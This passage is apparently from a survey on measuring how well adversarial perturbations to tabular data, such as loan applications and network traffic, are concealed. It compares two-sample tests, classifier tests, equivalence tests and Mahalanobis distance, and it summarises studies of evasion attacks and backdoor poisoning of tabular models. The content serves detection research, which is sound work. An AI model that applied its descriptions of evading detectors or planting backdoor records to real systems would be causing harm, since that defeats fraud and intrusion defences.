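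A poorly chosen bandwidth $\gamma$ can hide a difference even when the kernel is suitable. Nearly all pairs of distinct records have a similarity close to 0 if $\gamma$ is tiny, and close to 1 if it is huge. Analysts often set $\gamma$ to the median distance between records. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues note that no theory explains when this is a good choice. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) instead combines several kernels and bandwidths in one test, which raises its power (the probability of detecting a real difference).

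### Energy distance

The energy distance uses distances between records where MMD uses similarities. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two random clean records, and $Y$ and $Y'$ two random perturbed ones. In the form given by *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019), with $E$ for the average, it is:

$$ED = 2E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|$$

In the employment example, the average distance is 0.854 between a clean and a perturbed record, 0.707 between two clean records, and 0.854 between two perturbed records, so the energy distance is 0.146. For a single numerical column, the energy distance reduces to $2\int (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx$, which is closely related to the Wasserstein-1 distance. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the energy distance is an MMD with a kernel built from distances. The same permutation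 test gives its p-value.

The energy distance needs no bandwidth, but it depends on the units of each column, so the analyst has to rescale the columns first. Categorical columns also need an encoding or their own distance.

The Gower distance is popular for mixed tables but is a bad choice here. To compare two records, it scores each categorical column 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, scores each numeric column by the difference as a share of the column's range, and averages the scores. Because it treats every column separately, the resulting energy distance depends only on the marginal distributions. In the employment example this energy distance is zero, so testing whole records would tell the analyst nothing beyond what column-by-column tests already show. Straight-line distance on rescaled and one-hot encoded columns doesn't have this defect.

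There is little evidence on which method works best for tables like these. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Categorical Datasets* (2026), earlier comparisons of two-sample tests dealt almost exclusively with numeric data.

### How extra columns weaken the test

Suppose the loan table has 18 more yes/no columns, each evenly split, independent of the others and unchanged by the attack. Employment and salary still contradict each other in half the perturbed records. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, the squared MMD falls from 0.100 for the two columns alone to 0.0009 for all 20. By a large-sample approximation, each sample now needs nearly 500 rows for an even chance of detection, up from about 20. The extra columns add random variation to every distance between records, which makes a change in one pair of columns harder to detect.

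Reddi and colleagues showed this loss of power for changes to a single column. They drew two samples from bell-shaped distributions whose averages differed by 1 in the first column only, then added more and more columns with no difference. The power of the MMD test fell at every bandwidth they tried. Gretton and colleagues had reported that power hardly falls in high dimensions, but their simulation shifted every column, so each added column also added evidence of a difference. Reddi's simulation is the better guide to attacks that alter only a few fields, such as two fields of a loan application, and Gretton's is the better guide to attacks that nudge every field.

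Reddi and colleagues attribute some of the optimism about MMD to confusing estimation with testing. The error in an estimate of MMD does not grow with the number of columns, but the true value can shrink, as in the 20-column example, until it is much smaller than the error.

Changes that affect only the relationships between columns can be harder still to detect. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, studied tables with many columns and few or moderately many rows. They proved that MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel and the energy distance mainly respond here to differences in the columns' means and variances. If the marginal distributions are identical and only the relationships differ, the power of these tests does not approach 100 per cent. The guarantee for characteristic kernels still holds, because it assumes that the number of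 columns is fixed while the number of rows grows without limit. The problem probably doesn't affect a bank with 20 columns and thousands of applications, but it is more likely to affect a security firm with a few hundred programs described by 2,381 columns, as in the malware data of Acharya and Zhang.

### Training a classifier to separate the samples

The classifier two-sample test replaces the fixed notion of similarity with a trained model. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

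1. Label every record in one sample 0 and every record in the other 1, using samples of equal size.
2. Shuffle the records and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier has no difference to learn, so each held-out prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Accuracy on $n$ held-out records then has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 records, accuracy would exceed about 58 per cent by chance one time in 20.

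Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$, then at the 5 per cent level:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a classifier that has learned the rule about employment and salary, $\epsilon$ is 0.25, and 30 held-out records give a power of about 90 per cent. A classifier that is right 55 per cent of the time needs about 620 held-out records for a power of 80 per cent.

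Irrelevant columns make the rule harder for the classifier to find, but do no harm once it has found it. A flexible model can learn subtler differences but needs more training records, which leaves fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic because it counts only right and wrong answers. A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random perturbed record a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the AUC can give the test more power than accuracy.

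An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference between the samples, but another classifier might find one. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. In the employment example, each column has the same average in both samples, so the best weights are zero and the AUC is 0.5. A decision tree that splits first on employment and then on salary reaches 0.75. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) recommends well-tuned ensembles of boosted trees for telling real rows of a table from artificial ones. They suit tables with both numerical and categorical columns because rescaling a numerical column does not affect where a tree can split it, though some software still requires categories to be encoded.

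Perturbed records create a further difficulty because they are altered copies of clean ones. If the training set contains an original labelled "clean" and the held-out set contains its slightly perturbed copy, a classifier that has memorised the original will label the copy clean too, and its accuracy can fall below 50 per cent. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit-default datasets, similarly interprets an AUC below 0.5 for synthetic records as a sign of duplicated real rows rather than exceptional realism. Analysts can avoid the problem by perturbing one set of clean records and comparing the results with a different set.

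The classifier's output is easier to interpret than an MMD. Its accuracy relates directly to the share of records that an observer could tell apart, and its most important columns indicate where the samples differ. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) defines concealability by the errors of a classifier trained on normal sequences and their perturbed versions. This definition assumes that the observer has labelled examples of the attack, which a bank rarely has.

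### The first tests on attacked data

In 2017, MMD seemed a promising way to detect attacks. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied it to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and to two tables. The first table, DREBIN, describes 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They reduced its 545,333 yes/no columns to 955. The second, MicroRNA, holds blood-serum measurements from 3,966 people, 1,280 of them with breast cancer. They kept its five most useful columns.

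One study compared perturbed records with clean ones using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel, at the 5 per cent significance level. It repeated the test on 200 random draws for each sample size, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests found a difference. On clean data, about 95 per cent of tests correctly found no difference.

| Data | Fast gradient sign method | Saliency map method | Attack on support vector machines | Attack on decision trees |
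|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images) | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN (955 yes/no columns) | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA (5 numerical columns) | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

The table gives the smallest number of perturbed records needed for confident detection. The fast gradient sign method alters every column, while the saliency map and decision tree attacks alter only a few. On MNIST, the decision tree attack changed one pixel on average. The altered images had an MMD of 0.100 from the training data, slightly less than the 0.105 for clean test images.

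These results are less impressive than they look because some of the attacks were easy to detect. The fast gradient and support vector attacks put fractions into DREBIN's yes/no columns, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such values are straightforward to detect. On MicroRNA, the saliency map attack altered three of the five columns. The saliency map and decision tree attacks on DREBIN were harder cases because they changed only two of 955 columns per app, yet the test still needed no more than 50 records to detect them. A plausible explanation is that the attacks kept changing the same few influential columns, which would shift those columns substantially. A column-by-column test might have found that too, but the experiment did not include one.

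Every record in the suspicious sample was also perturbed, which is unlikely in practice. MMD falls in proportion to the share of perturbed records, so the number of records needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that share. An attack that takes 50 records to detect in a fully perturbed batch would take about 5,000 if one record in ten were perturbed. Grosse and colleagues point out that even a successful test doesn't identify which records were perturbed. To detect individual perturbed records, they trained the attacked model to recognise them as an extra class.

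### Why MMD missed attacks on images

Later in 2017, however, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported that the same kind of MMD test failed to detect attacks on more complex images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reproduced the failure on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They concluded that perturbed and clean images do come from different distributions, and that the earlier tests had missed this for three reasons.

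A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels treats all differences between images alike, wherever they occur. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the images partly by the values in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, which are the features it uses to decide. An attack may barely alter the pixels, but it has to alter something in the classifier's processing to change its answer.

The earlier tests also did not tune the kernel's bandwidth. Gao and colleagues used some of the clean and suspicious images to choose the kernel parameters that maximised the test's estimated power. They then ran the test on other images, because reusing the tuning images would produce too many false alarms.

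The remaining problem was that a permutation test assumes the records in each sample are independent, but an attacker may make several perturbed versions of one original. Gao and colleagues simulated this with four versions of each image, and the usual test then found a difference too often when there was none. They replaced the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the records' contributions to the test statistic by correlated random weights. The same concern applies to tables if a fraudster submits many variants of one loan application.

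With all three corrections, the test detected attacks more often than six existing two-sample tests, including a classifier test. Gao and colleagues used six attacks, each of which could change a colour value by at most 20 steps on a 255-step scale. Most experiments used 500 images for tuning and other sets of 500 for testing. On clean images from two other datasets, the false alarm rates were 5.3 and 4.9 per cent, close to the intended 5. Gao and colleagues also tried two versions of MMD based on features from other attack detectors, one using the Mahalanobis distance, but dropped both because they gave far too many false alarms on clean images.

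All of these results concern images. A neural network that classifies loan applications also has a second-to-last layer, so the method could carry over, but boosted trees have no such layer and would need a substitute. The study shows that an MMD test that finds no difference is weak evidence of concealment. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results depending on how the analyst represents the samples. An attack may escape detection by a test on the raw columns but be detected by one on the model's internal features.

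More recent results on images also suggest that an off-the-shelf MMD has only a modest advantage over column-by-column tests. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reports that MMD detected 27 per cent of the shifts created by removing classes of images from CIFAR-10, while the KS tests detected at most 13 per cent.

### Results on tables

Studies of attacks on tables rarely use any of these tests. The benchmark by He and colleagues scores concealment by sparsity, proximity, deviation and sensitivity, none of which compares a whole batch with clean data. One exception is *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest In-vehicle Network Intrusion* (2022), which applied MMD and energy distance to features of in-car network traffic. It found measurable differences between benign and perturbed traffic, but the tests worked only on large batches.

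The clearest recent evidence comes from a neural network that Bechtle and colleagues trained to recognise perturbed particle collisions. The network, in effect a classifier two-sample test, detected the perturbations even though the individual columns showed almost no sign of them. The problem in the employment example therefore also arises in practice. However, the columns were all numerical, and no published study appears to have compared MMD, energy distance and a classifier on attacked tables with many categories.

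Research on synthetic data uses such tests far more often. In that work, a generator produces artificial records, for example to protect the privacy of real customers, and researchers check how closely they resemble real ones. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) calls the classifier two-sample test the primary measure of realism in this field. *XGenBoost* (2026), which presents a generator based on boosted trees, tries 32 settings of the detector before measuring its AUC, which makes a low AUC more convincing evidence of realism. The same procedures would work on perturbed records but would have the same weaknesses.

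The choice of classifier is one of them. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes a widely used detection score that relies on logistic regression and converts an AUC of 0.5 into 1, the best possible score. The perturbed batch of loan applications would therefore get a perfect score, although half of its records show a combination that never occurs in the clean data.

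Even a good classifier may fail without anybody noticing. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) tested synthetic network traffic with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. For three generators, the AUC was almost 50 per cent and the F1 score was 0. The paper concludes that the classifier was deciding at random, but random guessing on an even mix would give an F1 score of about 50 per cent. The F1 score combines the share of target records found with the share of flagged records that are targets, so a score of 0 means that the classifier did not correctly identify a single target record. It may have put nearly everything into one class, so the result is poor evidence that the traffic was realistic.

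The same paper uses the quality report of the Synthetic Data Vault (SDV), a popular software package. The report's overall score is the average of two others, one for how well each column's distribution matches and one for how well the correlations between pairs of columns match. If the employment example sits in a table of 20 columns and nothing else has changed, the column score is 100 per cent. Only one of the 190 pairs has changed, and it scores 50 per cent, so the overall score is 99.9 per cent.

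*Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data* (2025) comes closest to applying such measures to perturbed rows. It added increasing amounts of noise to synthetic tables and recalculated several scores. The SDV fidelity score barely changed on any dataset. Another measure, FAED, changed sharply. On a network traffic dataset, its relative score fell from about −6 at the lowest noise level to −184 at the highest. Random noise is only a rough substitute for an attack, which changes records selectively to cross a model's decision boundary. But a score that barely changes under heavy noise is unlikely to reveal a careful perturbation, so a high score would be weak evidence that an attack is well concealed.

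## Choices that decide the result of a comparison

Even after an evaluator picks a measure, the result depends on which clean rows serve as the reference, which perturbed rows go into the comparison, and how many of each are used. Any of these choices can make the same attack look well concealed or obvious.

### The reference rows

Comparing a set of perturbed records with the originals they came from is the obvious choice, but a mistake in an ordinary two-sample test. The test assumes that the two samples are independent, each with its own chance variation, whereas an original and its altered copy have nearly all of their chance variation in common.

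Suppose loan amounts have a standard deviation of 2,800 marks, and an attack adds 210 marks to each of 1,000 loans. A test that compares averages finds a difference at the 5 per cent level only if the gap is at least about 245 marks. If the altered loans are compared with 1,000 other clean loans, the gap varies around 210 by chance, and the test detects the attack about 39 per cent of the time. If they are compared with their originals, the gap is always exactly 210 marks, so the test never detects the attack. If the attack adds 260 marks, the detection rate is 55 per cent against other loans and 100 per cent against the originals. A bank compares new applications with other people's applications, so the relevant rates are 39 and 55 per cent. A test designed for pairs would detect a rise of a single mark in every loan, but it needs the originals, which the bank doesn't have.

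Grosse and colleagues reduced the problem of comparing originals with their own altered copies by drawing both batches of digit images at random from 60,000. With 1,000 images in each batch, only about 17 originals would have their altered copies in the other batch. Random drawing is not enough for a table of 1,000 rows, so the evaluator has to set the reference rows aside before perturbing the others.

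The perturbed rows should also be ones that the attacked model was not trained on. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier's own training images and found that the altered images depended on one another more than clean images do, by up to 13 per cent on their dependence score. The usual test then raised too many false alarms, as it does with several altered versions of one image. A sound design therefore splits the clean data into three parts, one to train the model, one to perturb and one to serve as the reference.

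### Which class the rows come from

Attackers often have a reason to alter only one class of record, such as fraudulent payments. If an evaluator perturbs only those records and compares them with all clean records, the result mixes the effect of the attack with the existing difference between fraudulent and legitimate payments.

Suppose 30 per cent of applicants default, and 60 per cent of defaulters have an overdrawn account, against 30 per cent of the others. Overall, 39 per cent of applicants have an overdrawn account, so the unaltered records of defaulters differ from the clean data for all applicants by a total variation distance of 0.21. If an attack lowers the share of overdrawn accounts among defaulters from 60 to 40 per cent, this distance falls to 0.01, and the altered records look cleaner than the originals. The distance from the clean records of defaulters alone rises from 0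 to 0.20.

*Failing Loudly* shows how strong this effect can be in experiments on images. A test on 20 images found a difference in 37 per cent of runs when some of the images were rotated, moved and zoomed, and in every run when the batch also contained only one class. This test compared the outputs of an image classifier, which respond to the mix of classes. But a test on a summary that used no class labels showed the same pattern with batches of 100 images, where the rate rose from 40 to 100 per cent.

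The evaluator can compare perturbed records with clean records of their original class or of the class the model now assigns to them. Comparing them with the original class shows what the attack altered. Comparing them with the predicted class is closer to what a bank can do in practice, since a bank that has just approved an application doesn't know that the applicant will default. Itzhakev and colleagues also use the predicted class when they judge individual records.

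It is unclear whether tests against the predicted class or the original class detect more. Grosse and colleagues write that tests against the predicted class are more effective, but their table of results indicates the opposite. Tests against the original class never need more records than tests against the predicted class. For the decision tree attack on digit images, they need 50, while tests against the predicted class fail even with 500. Either the text or the column labels must be wrong. Both versions often needed fewer records than a test on all classes together. For the fast gradient attack on Android apps, the number fell from 50 to 10.

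### Failed and successful attacks

When an attack fails on a record, it may leave that record unchanged or nearly so. If an attack succeeds on 20 per cent of records and leaves the rest unchanged, comparing all the records makes every column-by-column difference five times smaller than comparing only the successful ones. A weak attack then looks well concealed because it changed few records.

Keeping only the successful records causes a different error, because they are not a random selection. Suppose 40 per cent of applicants ask for less than 2,000 marks, and an attack succeeds on all of them and on nobody else. Every successful record then has a small loan, so the total variation distance for the loan amount is 0.6 even though the attack never changed that column. The evaluator can detect this by running the same comparison on the original versions of the successful records, where any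 difference comes from the selection.

A comparison should leave out records that the model misclassifies without any attack. They would count as successful attacks that needed no change, which would inflate both the success rate and the measured concealment. This is one of the doubts about Acharya and Zhang's malware results.

A comparison also has to report the success rate alongside the distance, because improving one can worsen the other. When Gao and colleagues optimised an attack on images to lower the test statistic as well as cause misclassification, the share of images misclassified fell from 100 to 61 per cent, and their test still detected the batch.

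### Clean rows as a baseline

Two batches of clean records also differ from each other, so the distance between clean and altered data should be compared with the distance between clean samples. The simplest way to get this baseline is to split clean data at random many times, into samples of the same sizes as in the real comparison, and measure the distance between the samples in each split. Running a test on these splits also shows how often it raises a false alarm, which *USAD* (2026), a study of detecting attacks in batches of data, defines as declaring a clean batch adversarial.

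A ready-made split can be a poor baseline. *Failing Loudly* found a difference between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits, which are supposed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. Grosse and colleagues had used the distance between these two sets as their clean baseline, so that baseline may include a small real difference as well as chance variation. A bank faces the same problem if its reference rows date from last year and its perturbed rows from this year. Comparing the reference rows with clean rows from this year would show how much of the distance is due to time.

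Harmless changes can also produce large distances. In the same experiments by Grosse and colleagues, mirroring the digits gave an MMD of 0.306, more than the 0.281 from a mild version of the fast gradient attack. A large distance therefore shows that the data have changed, but not that anyone attacked them.

### Random noise of equal size

Using noise as a control can show whether an attack's effect comes from its design or only from the size of its changes. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used this control to measure how well attacks fool a model. They tested XGBoost, a conventional ensemble of decision trees, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are trained in advance on many tables and classify new rows by consulting labelled examples supplied with them.

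Nassiri and colleagues used two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 columns and N-BaIoT with 114. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and they averaged the results of five runs. They attacked only rows that the model had classified correctly. The attack could change each column by no more than a fixed limit, which they set between 0.05 and 0.5 standard deviations. For the control, they added random noise to every column, within the same limit in either direction, and kept the values within the same range as the attack. They subtracted the share of rows misclassified under noise from the share misclassified under attack.

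| Model | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 (percentage points) | Gap on N-BaIoT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at a budget of 0.20 | 54.3 at 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 at 0.05, but 0.6 at 0.50 | 0.1 at 0.05, but 51.4 at 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at 0.30 | 52.0 at 0.10 |

The gap of 0.6 points for TabICL shows most clearly why the control is needed. At that budget the attack often caused misclassifications, but noise did so almost as often, so the success rate alone would have been a poor measure of the attack. Noise could cause many errors even where a gap remained. On N-BaIoT at the largest budget, XGBoost misclassified 64.7 per cent of the attacked rows and 26.1 per cent of the noisy ones.

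However, the control's changes do not quite match the attack's in size, because random amounts up to the budget average only half the budget, while an attack can use all of it in every column. Part of the gap may therefore come from larger changes rather than better-aimed ones. A stricter control would keep the size of every change the attack made and randomise only its direction.

Nassiri and colleagues measured wrong answers, but the same control would also work for concealability. An evaluator would measure how far the attacked records and the noisy records each are from the reference rows. If the two distances are similar, they reflect little more than the size of the changes. If the attacked records are closer, the attack has preserved some structure that noise destroys. Both sets must go through the same rounding and category rules, or the noisy records will look worse merely because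 of their decimals.

### The share of perturbed rows

A mostly clean batch makes an attack harder to detect with any of these measures, not only with MMD. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean records, $Q$ that of perturbed ones, and $\pi$ the share of perturbed records in the batch. The batch then differs from clean data by

$$(1-\pi)P + \pi Q - P = \pi\,(Q-P)$$

If 2 per cent of the records in a batch are perturbed, the KS statistic, the total variation distance, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the MMD are each a fiftieth of what they would be if every record were perturbed. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of rows, so detecting the smaller difference takes about $50^2$, or 2,500, times as many rows.

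In the earlier example with three categories, where one record in ten moved from the first category to the third, a chi-square test needed about 193 rows in each sample. At a share of 2 per cent, it needs about 430,000. This is slightly less than 2,500 times as many because the third category is rarer in the mixed batch and so varies less by chance. The PSI drops from 0.063 to 0.00003, far below any threshold a bank would use.

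Experiments confirm the direction of the effect. When Grosse and colleagues mixed clean records into their suspicious batches, the test became less reliable as the clean share grew. In *Failing Loudly*, column-by-column tests on a classifier's outputs found 61 per cent of the changes with 50 images when every image in the batch was affected. With one image in ten affected, they found only 54 per cent with 1,000 images. This loss is smaller than the formula predicts, probably because the average includes some drastic changes that are easy to find at any share. The paper suggests looking for individual outliers when the share of affected images is that low. A detector that judges each record separately has the same detection rate at any share, although more of its alarms will be false when the share is low.

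The share matters most when someone tampers with training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a few records that carry a hidden pattern and a false label, so that the model later gives the attacker's chosen answer for any record with that pattern. Nassiri and colleagues planted 10 records among the 2,000 labelled examples from CIC-IDS2017. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9 per cent of the malicious traffic with the pattern as harmless, and TabICL did so for 99.7 per cent.

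A batch can pass a column-by-column comparison even when its planted records are easy to spot. Ten planted records in 2,000 can raise a column's KS statistic by at most 0.005, while a test with 2,000 rows in each sample detects a difference only when the statistic reaches about 0.043. One version of the pattern sets the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple check of each column's range would catch.

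Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, describe a backdoor attack that changes both numbers and categories. They altered 2 per cent of the training records and then ran Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector. On a table of personal incomes, it flagged 520 of 26,048 records, none of which were among the 520 altered ones. Picking 520 records at random would have caught about ten. The small share of altered records cannot by itself explain a result worse than guessing, so either the detector scored the altered records as more ordinary than the average clean record, or something went wrong in the experiment.

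### Finding no difference is not finding similarity

A large p-value does not prove that an attack is concealed, because a test on few rows finds no difference between almost any two samples. An evaluator can therefore make an attack look concealed by testing fewer records. Researchers sometimes treat a large p-value as proof anyway. Gao and colleagues, for instance, write in their introduction that two samples come from the same distribution if the p-value is above the threshold.

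An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin $\theta$, the largest distance at which two distributions still count as similar. The test assumes that the true distance is at least $\theta$, and the evaluator may claim similarity only if the data give strong enough evidence against this. With too few rows, the test cannot support the claim. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) traces the method to drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

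For a single yes/no column, a confidence interval can also be used to test equivalence. Suppose 30 per cent of clean accounts and 32 per cent of perturbed ones are overdrawn, and the evaluator has set a margin of 5 percentage points. If the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero, the two shares are equivalent at the 5 per cent level.

| Rows in each sample | p-value of the ordinary test | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Similar within 5 points? |
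|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | −8.8 to 12.8 | not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | −1.4 to 5.4 | not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.9 to 3.1 | yes |

The ordinary test finds no difference in the two cases with too little data to show similarity, but it finds a difference in the only case where the evaluator can be confident that the difference is small.

For whole tables, Liu and Gandy offer two equivalence tests based on MMD. One assumes that the estimate varies around the true value in a bell shape. This assumption fails when the true distance is close to zero, so with a small margin the test declares similarity too often. Their other test relies on the fact that the true distance cannot exceed the measured distance plus the distance of each sample from its own population. The evaluator estimates the last two by resampling each sample with replacement and measuring how far the resamples lie from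 it. Let $\eta$ be the value that their sum exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. The evaluator claims similarity if

$$\widehat{MMD} + \eta < \theta$$

This version is more conservative and needs more rows, but in experiments its rate of false claims of similarity stayed within the 5 per cent limit. It suits concealability better because a useful margin there would be small.

Choosing the margin is difficult because an MMD of 0.05, for example, has no everyday meaning. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test would have a good chance, such as 80 per cent, of detecting that two identical distributions are similar. They tried this on images of the digit 1 mixed with a growing share of 3s. With no 3s, the test detected the similarity nearly every time, so the margin was wider than necessary. The rule also gives small samples a wide margin, because it is based on the differences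 the data can resolve rather than those a bank would tolerate.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, mention a more natural benchmark, the distance between two known datasets. A bank could use the distance between two years of clean applications. They also found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart, so a margin borrowed from one table may be too loose for another. Their test allows a margin but starts from the assumption that the distributions are close, so finding no evidence against closeness does not prove it. A permutation test cannot supply the test's threshold, because shuffling rows between the samples is valid only if the two distributions are identical.

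For a single column of categories, a margin of 0.02 in total variation distance means that nobody looking only at that column could sort an even mix of clean and perturbed records with more than 51 per cent accuracy. The margin has to apply to the perturbed records alone, because a batch with 2 per cent perturbed records is always within 0.02 of clean data, however absurd those records are.

### A proposed single score

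Tajalli and colleagues write that researchers have no accepted measure of how imperceptible a change to a table is, and sketch what one might contain. They call it the tabular imperceptibility score:

$$TIS = f(FLS, IF)$$

The first part, feature-level similarity, compares each value in the altered record with its clean original, perhaps using an ordinary distance measure. The second, interaction fidelity, rewards or penalises the record according to how well it preserves the relationships between columns. They expect the second part to be harder because these relationships vary between datasets and may need a specialist to specify them.

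It makes sense to include relationships between columns, because column-by-column measures miss a lot. But the score compares each record with its own original, so it measures how much the record changed, as proximity and sparsity do, and not how ordinary it looks. A single score would also not show which part had failed, since a record with many small, consistent changes could score the same as one with a single obvious contradiction.

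Tajalli and colleagues do not specify the function $f$, the weights, or the exact measure for each part. They did not calculate the score for any data, including data from their own attack, so it is not known whether records with better scores are harder for people or detectors to find.

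## Measuring how far a single record lies from the clean data

To decide which of this month's loan applications to investigate, a bank needs a measure of how unusual each record is compared with the clean data. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Write $x$ for the record, $\mu$ for the list of column averages in the clean data, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix. This matrix holds each column's variance (the square of its standard deviation) and, for every pair of columns, a figure for how strongly they vary together. The distance is

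$$MD(x,\mu)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

With one column, this is the number of standard deviations between the record and the average. With several uncorrelated columns, it is the straight-line distance between them after rescaling every column to a standard deviation of 1. If columns are correlated, a difference from the average counts for less in directions where clean records vary a lot and for more where they hardly vary.

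Suppose large loans usually run for a long time, so that amount and term have a correlation of 0.9. For a loan that is $a$ standard deviations above the average amount and $b$ above the average term,

$$MD^2=\frac{a^2-1.8\,ab+b^2}{0.19}$$

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is $1-0.9^2$. A loan one standard deviation above average in both columns has a squared distance of 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, and so a distance of 1.03. A loan one standard deviation above average in amount but one below in term has a squared distance of 3.8/0.19 = 20, and so a distance of 4.47. Both loans are the same straight-line distance from the centre, 1.41, and neither has an odd value in any column. The second stands out because large loans over short terms are rare in this data.

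The analyst flags a record when its distance exceeds a chosen limit. If clean records follow a multivariate normal distribution, meaning a bell shape in every direction, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are columns. With two columns, 95 per cent of clean records have a squared distance below 5.99, so a distance below 2.45. Of the two loans, only the second exceeds this limit. The outlier rate is the share of perturbed records beyond the limit, which is the rule's detection rate. The false positive rate, the share of clean records beyond the limit, should be 5 per cent.

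Columns in real tables often lack the assumed bell shape. Suppose half of a bank's loans run for 12 months and half for 60. The average is 36 months, so a 36-month loan gets a distance of zero in this column, although the bank has never made one.

Rare categories cause the opposite error. A record's Mahalanobis distance is never smaller than its distance from the mean in any single column, measured in standard deviations. If a zero-or-one column equals 1 in a share $p$ of clean records, each of those records has a squared distance of at least $(1-p)/p$. For a country of birth shared by 0.5 per cent of applicants, that minimum is 199. In a table with 105 columns, the limit on the squared distance is about 130, so the rule flags every applicant born there, even if the rest of the application is ordinary.

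One-hot encoding leaves the covariance matrix without an inverse, because the entries for each categorical feature always add up to 1 in clean data. The analyst must drop one entry per feature or use a substitute for the inverse. The two methods can give different distances for a record in which an attack has left fractional values in these entries.

### How far a record moved and where it ended up

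In their 2024 paper on imperceptibility, He and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to measure deviation, one of their seven properties. Their formula, however, has the original record $x$ in place of the average, with $x'$ for the perturbed record:

$$MD(x',x)=\sqrt{(x'-x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x'-x)}$$

This measures how far the record moved, in units that reflect the shape of the clean data, but not whether it ended up among clean records.

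In the loan example, a genuine applicant who wants a large loan over a short term is at a distance of 4.47 from the centre. If an attack changes both values to the average, the deviation is 4.47, even though the perturbed record is now at the centre. A second applicant is 1.4 standard deviations above average in amount and 0.4 above in term, at a distance of 2.42, just inside the limit. Raising the amount by 0.1 standard deviations and cutting the term by 0.1 gives a deviation of only 0.45, but moves the record to a distance of 2.84, outside the limit.

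Their sensitivity measure adds up the changes in the numerical columns, each divided by the column's standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$SEN(x',x)=\sum_{j}\frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

For the German Credit applicant from the beginning, if the standard deviations of term, amount and age are about 12 months, 2,800 marks and 11 years, the sensitivity is 0.61 + 0.79 + 0.49, or about 1.9. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure ignores correlations, so the sensitivity would be the same if the amount had fallen by as much instead of rising.

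He and colleagues ran five attacks on three models and five datasets. The datasets cover personal incomes (Adult), German loans, criminal defendants (COMPAS), diabetes and breast cancer. The models are logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. Two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones, set a fixed limit on how much each column can change. The other three, DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for a small change that alters the model's answer. LowProFool handles only numerical columns, so they ran it on only two datasets. They left out the Carlini-Wagner attack on the support vector classifier because it succeeded on fewer than 30 per cent of records.

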